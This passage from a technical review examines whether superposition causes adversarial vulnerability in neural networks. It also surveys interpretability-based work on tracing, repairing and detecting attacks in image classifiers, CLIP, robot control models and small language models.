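| Stage 4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 | 2.8 |

A plotting error in the first version of the paper made the difference look larger than it was, and Gorton and Lewis corrected it in September 2025. In the corrected figures, the increase under PGD is modest until the last stage, where the count nearly triples.

The superposition-vulnerability hypothesis predicts this rise, but so do other explanations. If attacks work by adding brittle patterns to an image, the features for those patterns will become active. An SAE may also need more features to describe activations unlike those it was trained on. However, the one-step attack left the count in the last stage almost unchanged.

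### Whether the results conflict

The two studies may well be compatible. ImageNet has 100 times as many classes as CIFAR-10, so a ResNet-18 that has spare capacity on CIFAR-10 could have too little on ImageNet. It would then be in the scarcity regime, where adversarial training is expected to reduce the number of features.

The measures could also disagree about the same network. The number of effective features, F, depends on how many features a layer uses across all pictures, while reconstruction with a fixed limit depends mainly on how many it uses in each one. A layer that draws on 1,000 features but needs only ten for any given picture would have a higher F, and be easier to reconstruct, than a layer with 100 features that uses 50 at a time. Applying both measures to the same robust and ordinary networks would show whether there is a conflict to explain.

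Bereska and colleagues write in their abstract that the growth in features contradicts the hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability. In their later discussion, they are more careful and leave the causal question open. They are right to do so, for two reasons.

More effective features need not mean more superposition, in the sense of a layer storing more features than it has neurons. The researchers report growth relative to the undefended network. A layer with 512 neurons and 100 effective features could double its feature count and still have enough neurons to store each feature separately. The growth came mostly in large networks and on easy tasks, where spare capacity is most likely.

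The other is that a network can become robust without reducing its overlaps. The damage from interference also depends on how far the attacker can move each feature, and adversarial training could make every feature harder to move, for instance by basing it on large shapes instead of fine texture. A network with more features, each less sensitive to small pixel changes, might then be harder to fool even with more overlap.

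The findings therefore refute the prediction that robustness *must* reduce superposition, but they leave open whether interference causes adversarial examples. They still weaken the hypothesis in practice, because if superposition can rise or fall as a network becomes robust, measuring a network's superposition will not show how easy it is to attack. Bereska and colleagues suggest testing the cause directly by building networks with softmax linear units, a type of neuron designed to discourage features from sharing space, and measuring whether these networks resist attacks better.

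### Deep, narrow networks

Casper raised an older objection in the 2023 post that supplied most of Bereska's four links. He argued that if narrow layers have more superposition, and superposition makes networks easy to fool, then deep, narrow networks should be less robust than shallow, wide ones with the same accuracy and number of parameters. Huang and colleagues had found the opposite in 2022.

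A commenter replied that the hypothesis makes no such prediction, since two networks with the same features and the same number of neurons should have similar amounts of superposition. Casper answered that a thinner layer must hold more information per neuron to hold the same total amount.

Both have a point. A layer connecting 200 neurons to 200 others has 40,000 weights, and so do four layers that each connect 100 to 100. The narrow design has twice as many neurons in total but half as many in each layer. The narrow network is therefore more crowded if every layer must carry all the features at once, but it may be less crowded if each layer can deal with some features and discard them. Depth also changes what a network can compute, which could itself affect robustness. The objection is therefore moderate evidence against the hypothesis, and measuring F/N in both kinds of network would either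 strengthen or remove it.

### Neurons that are easy to read

In late 2026 several researchers questioned how much superposition trained networks contain. Much of the original evidence for superposition came from InceptionV1, an image classifier in which single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. One of its best-known circuits showed a car detector apparently spreading into a set of dog neurons. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire, who found that circuit with Chris Olah in 2019, now considers this a misreading. He argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that no later part of the network uses that combination of neurons, so the dog neurons were not storing a car in superposition.

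Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with design changes that help deep layers learn, keeping its size and training data the same. The share of last-layer neurons that were easy to interpret rose from almost none to 99–100%. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller ones learned broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, whereas superposition would suggest that they pack unrelated things together. The essay is informal, and Cammarata calls its claims a working hypothesis.

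Other evidence comes from language models. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main function, counting positive and negative activations separately. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a related model and found that its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They accept that some neurons mix unrelated concepts. Their coauthor Owen Lewis had argued alongside Gorton that superposition is a major cause of adversarial examples. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's activity as sparsely as SAE features do.

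*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron was active for two seemingly unrelated inputs, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it added the word "John". In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

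These findings undercut an old argument for superposition, which infers it from neurons that each respond to several features. A network could store its features in perpendicular directions that do not line up with its neurons, and every neuron would then respond to several features without any interference between them. Bereska and colleagues found a related mismatch with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training. Dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half, although earlier work had shown that it makes neurons respond to more features.

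The findings also cast some doubt on feature counts made with SAEs. If one neuron covers many kinds of car, an SAE with a large dictionary may list each kind as a separate feature, which would raise F even though the network represents them as one family.

However, clean neurons in one part of a network do not rule out superposition elsewhere. Each neuron in a transformer adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, a running list of numbers that every layer reads and adds to (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*). Llama-3.1-8B, the model with the "John" neuron, has about 459,000 neurons and a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so there are about 112 vectors per dimension and they cannot all be perpendicular. Many may point in nearly the same direction because they carry the same concept. If they don't, the stream is crowded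 even though each neuron is clean. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects compression in the stream but not in the neurons.

A neuron with a clear main function is still vulnerable to attack. Researchers judge what a neuron does largely by its strong activations on ordinary inputs, whereas an attacker adds up many effects that are each normally too weak to matter. Switching off the weak activations did little harm on ordinary text, but that does not show what they could do if someone pushed them all in the same direction. The number of neurons involved also depends on the model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger ones need a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment but a larger number of them, about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in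 the smallest.

Cammarata's retrained image classifiers are the most useful of these networks for testing the superposition-vulnerability hypothesis. They have the same size and training data as the original InceptionV1 but much clearer neurons. If they also have less interference, the hypothesis predicts that they will be harder to fool, which anyone could check by attacking both versions with the same budget.

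## Tracing attacks inside networks and building defences

Bereska's other three experiments depend on knowing which part of a network an attack disrupts. The proposal aimed to go beyond a 2024 study by García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo, *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, which had found such a part in GPT-2 Small, a language model with 117 million parameters. The study examined how the model completes three-letter acronyms. Given "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", the model should continue with "O".

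They first looked for the circuit using activation patching. They replaced the output of each of the model's 144 attention heads (the components that move information between words) with that head's output on a prompt with a different third word. Three heads mattered most, and they appeared to attend to the third word and copy its capital letter.

Next, the researchers generated 1,000 acronyms that the model gets wrong. An attacker can't change a word slightly, as they could a pixel, so the search took gradient steps in the model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words, and moved to the nearest real noun each time. Third words beginning with A or S were heavily over-represented among the failures.

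Finally, the researchers located the fault. The model's final scores are roughly a sum of contributions from its parts, so they could calculate how much each head raised or lowered each letter's score. When the third word began with A, head 10.10, one of the three heads, caused most of the error by consistently favouring Q. It did the same when the word began with S.

This diagnoses a weak spot, but not an adversarial example in the strict sense, because the search could swap in any noun, which changes the correct answer along with the input. García-Carrasco and colleagues left repair to future work. Repair would be difficult because head 10.10 also provides much of the model's ability to handle acronyms, so switching it off would damage its performance on acronyms in general.

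### An algorithm that researchers already know

Interpretability can do more when researchers know the whole algorithm a network uses. One example is modular addition, or clock arithmetic, in which 7 + 8 = 3 on a 12-hour clock. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, recounts how Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered small transformers that had learned this task. The networks represent each number as an angle on a circle and add the angles.

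They use several circles at once, each with its own frequency k. With P numbers on the clock, the number a has the angle 2πka/P. In an idealised version of the algorithm, the score for each possible answer c is:

score(c) = Σₖ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/P)

Every term reaches its maximum when c is the correct answer, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

The 2026 study *Attacking the Representation Manifold* used this knowledge to predict that efficient attacks would target the frequencies the network uses. It divided any change to the embeddings into a part that shifts the angles and a part that changes the amplitudes, which are the sizes of the circles. In the formula, shifting the angles moves the highest score towards another answer. Changing the amplitudes only changes the weights of the terms, which all peak at the correct answer, so it cannot cause an error by itself unless a weight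 becomes zero or negative.

Successful PGD attacks did concentrate on those frequencies. Like the match Stevinson and colleagues found, this is weak evidence, because PGD follows the gradient. A better test was to build attacks from the algorithm and restrict them to the network's own frequencies. These attacks were competitive with PGD, which had full access to the network. They could have failed badly if the network had relied on something else, so the test is close to what Bereska had in mind when proposing attacks as tests of an interpretation.

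The researchers could also predict how well attacks would transfer between two networks from how much their features overlapped. Networks can learn to do the same sums using different frequencies, so transfer here depends on what each network learned as well as on the data.

An attacker can shift the angle on a circle even without superposition, when every circle has its own perpendicular dimensions. The study therefore supports the view of Stevinson and colleagues that adversarial vulnerability does not require superposition.

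The study links the robustness gained from adversarial training to a wider range of frequencies. A small example of my own, not from the study, shows why more frequencies would help. On a 12-hour clock with only the frequency k = 1, the correct answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.87. Adding k = 5 separates the neighbours from the correct answer, which now scores 2, while the best wrong answer scores 1. If the combined representation keeps the same total length, an attacker must move it by 50% of that length to change the answer, up from 26% with one frequency. However, each extra frequency uses more of the network's capacity because it needs two more dimensions.

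In Elimadi's toy models, by contrast, adversarial training made the network drop features. The two results are compatible because the dropped features were so faint that an attacker could easily overwrite them, whereas each extra frequency here is another check on the same answer. A network under attack may keep whatever features still help it, which could mean more features or fewer.

The modular addition study is the most complete test of Bereska's approach, but it covers small networks doing arithmetic. Even in these networks, researchers need to check which algorithm a network has learned. Memana found that a single neuron trained on modular addition does not always converge to one frequency.

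### Comparing robust and ordinary language models

In *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, Elimadi (2026) made the comparison in a language model. Elimadi trained seven copies of GPT-2 Small on the same additional billion tokens (words or word fragments), one normally and six against PGD attacks on their embeddings. An attack raised the loss by 0.36 in the most robust copy and by 1.64 in the normally trained one.

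Both copies remained over 99% accurate at working out who receives something, such as completing "Anna and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a bag to" with "Anna". On this task, the robust model used 1,196 SAE features and the ordinary one used 1,612. An SAE also reconstructed the robust model's activations with 2.65% less error, in line with what Gorton and Lewis found in image classifiers.

Elimadi then measured the circuit's size. The method keeps the most important connections and gives all the others the values they would have if the names in the prompt were swapped. Faithfulness is the share of the model's normal performance that the kept connections recover, where 0% is its performance when every connection has its swapped-name value. The table shows how many of the 32,491 connections each model needed.

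| Faithfulness | Ordinary model | Robust model |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At 90% and 95%, the robust model needed far fewer connections. The same was true of the other three robust models that passed Elimadi's checks, and of a pair trained on different text. Elimadi tested only certain circuit sizes, so the counts are coarse, but the gap at 95% is too large to be explained by this.

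It is less clear that the robust model computes its answer more simply. Swapping thousands of connections disturbs a network, and adversarial training trains a network to withstand disturbance. The robust model may therefore need fewer intact connections because errors in the rest do less harm. The training also lowered the model's score from 0.67 to 0.44 on a second task, naming a year later than a given one.

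Bereska wanted researchers to write out each model's decision process in symbols, and a count of 2,000 connections falls far short of that. Researchers have compared the circuits or algorithms of robust and ordinary models only in small models such as these. They have designed attacks from a known algorithm only for the modular addition networks.

Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, studied a different kind of robustness in a larger image classifier. They trained a vision transformer further on blurred or noisy photographs. Accuracy on blurred pictures rose from 64.9% to as much as 75.3%, but training on blur did not help with noise. After training, the SAE features of a clean picture and its blurred copy were about as similar as before. The paper calls this adversarial training, but nobody chose the blur or noise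 to fool the model, so the result is weak evidence about worst-case attacks. The researchers also did not try to repair what they found.

### Repairing a weakness

The most successful repair deals with misleading words written on a picture, a cruder attack than altered pixels. Such words can fool CLIP, a family of models that match images to written descriptions. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced this weakness to a small set of attention heads in the second half of the network that pass on the text's content.

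The researchers ranked the attention heads by how much attention each paid to the part of a picture containing text. They then switched heads off one at a time, keeping each change only if it helped against the attack, and stopped before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by a percentage point. They switched off at most 10.1% of the heads. Accuracy on pictures with misleading labels rose by up to 22 percentage points on a 100-class version of ImageNet. The method requires no retraining, and it worked on models with more than a billion parameters.

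Hufe and colleagues also showed that these heads cause the weakness. Making the heads attend less to the picture reduced the written word's influence on the answer, and making them attend more increased it. This is nearly all of Bereska's repair experiment, in which researchers find a circuit, remove it and measure the gain. It worked partly because recognising objects rarely requires reading, so the model could perform almost as well without the circuit. A system that has to read road signs could not do without it.

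In *Detect and Suppress*, Horiba, Aoki and colleagues (2026) tried a similar repair on models that control robots. The attacker puts a specially designed patch into the camera image. The researchers found an SAE feature that activated when the patch appeared, and trained a simple detector to suppress that feature only during an attack. The table gives the share of simulated tasks completed by π0.5, the stronger of the two models they tested.

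| Condition | No defence | Suppression when detected | Constant suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 54.4% | 54.6% | 35.2% |
| Patch appears 3 times | 46.8% | 49.2% | 9.4% |
| Patch appears 10 times | 26.0% | 32.4% | 16.2% |

The gains are small for a test with 500 attempts per condition. With ten appearances, the real detector did better than a perfect one (32.4% against 29.2%), which suggests that differences of a few points may be chance. On the second model, the defence added at most 1.4 points, and it took away 4.8 when there was no attack. The harm from constant suppression shows that the feature, or its direction, also matters for normal behaviour. Horiba and colleagues leave unseen attacks to future work.

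### Training for sparser or more separate features

Another way to use interpretability is to give a network cleaner features from the start. *Beyond Interpretability* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary image features with features trained to respond to one concept each. With correct training labels, accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes was about the same, at 66.8% and 66.7%. When 90% of the training labels were randomised, accuracy was 34.4% with ordinary features and 48.1% with the cleaner ones. The cleaner features also did better on images with random noise. But, as in the toy models, random errors are much easier to tolerate than attacks.

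*Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers* (2025) tested a simpler kind of sparsity against actual attacks. The classifiers received images compressed with either ordinary principal component analysis, which combines all the pixels into each component, or a sparse version, which builds each component from only a few. As the attacks grew stronger, the classifiers with sparse components lost accuracy more gradually.

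Sparsity can explain this without superposition. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε, an attacker can move a component by up to ε times the sum of its absolute weights. For a component of length 1, that sum is 28 if the weight is spread evenly over 784 pixels, and 7 if it is spread evenly over 49. The attacker can therefore move the sparse component only a quarter as far, whether or not it overlaps with any other.

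Stronger evidence would come from reducing the overlap between features while keeping a network's size and accuracy the same. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) concludes that it is still unresolved whether this improves robustness. The strongest control in the survey was the toy task of Stevinson and colleagues, but removing the overlap in that task required giving the network more dimensions.

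### Detectors and readable gradients

Even a correct account of a network's internals may not be the best tool for defending it. EleutherAI, a research group, used attribution patching, a faster approximation of activation patching, to build detectors for unusual behaviour in language models. None consistently did better than simpler detectors that used only the model's activations. The group also found that standard techniques could detect adversarial images fairly easily, but did not test whether an attacker could also fool the detectors.

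A later result is more favourable to interpretability. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes a detector that counts how many attack-related SAE features an image activates. On the kind of images used to build it, the detector did no better overall than a baseline using raw activations. On other kinds, such as medical images after training on everyday photographs, about 30% of the baseline's alarms were false on average, compared with below 10% in most cases for the SAE detector when it combined several layers. SAE features may therefore help with unfamiliar images, but the detector's success against unfamiliar attacks depended heavily on which layer it used.

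A weak defence can also look strong because the model's internals are readable. In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed a defence that gives a classifier several noisy copies of an image at different resolutions and combines predictions from several of its layers. The defence seemed robust, and it also seemed interpretable because cat-like shapes appeared when an attacker altered a blank image to push the classifier towards "cat".

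Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its published code and attacked it again with a budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy fell from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10, and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. The original tests were unreliable because of gradient masking, in which the gradient no longer points towards nearby adversarial examples, so attacks that follow it fail to find them. In the new attack, the researchers averaged over the defence's random noise and used a simple mean in place of its unusual way of combining predictions. They then tested the resulting images against the full defence.

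Fort found a bug in the first version of the re-evaluation that had allowed changes up to ten times larger than the budget. The figures above come from the corrected version and are still low enough to refute the original claim of high robustness.

This case shows that a network can have a readable gradient and still be easy to fool, even though robust networks tend to have readable saliency maps. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) gives a reason for this tendency. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget acts as an ℓ1 penalty on the gradient, which leaves a cleaner map, but a gradient can also be readable for other reasons.

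### How far researchers can trust the tools

All of these repairs and comparisons depend on interpretability tools that can be wrong. In their field survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) list several known faults in SAEs. Some features never become active, and others duplicate each other. A narrow feature can activate in place of a broader one, so the broad feature stays inactive on some inputs where it should be active. Retraining an SAE from a different random start can produce different features.

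The last fault is a particular problem for defences that act on a single feature, like that of Horiba and colleagues. Elimadi's comparison is less affected, because three SAEs were trained on each model and the robust model used fewer features with all three. Barez and colleagues warn that partial or incorrect understanding can create false confidence, and they are unsure whether current methods can deal with the most serious failures of AI systems. They count adversarial robustness among the open problems.

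Attacks can help by testing the interpretability tools. Li, Srinivas and colleagues, in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that an SAE's account of which concepts a text contains should withstand small changes to the text, and they test this by searching for changes that alter the account. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) applies a stricter test to circuits. It checks every value that the rest of the network could take for any input within a small perturbation budget, and a circuit passes only if none of these values changes its output by more than a set tolerance. The usual methods replace each part outside the circuit with a single value, such as zero or an average, so a circuit could pass them and still fail on a slightly altered input.
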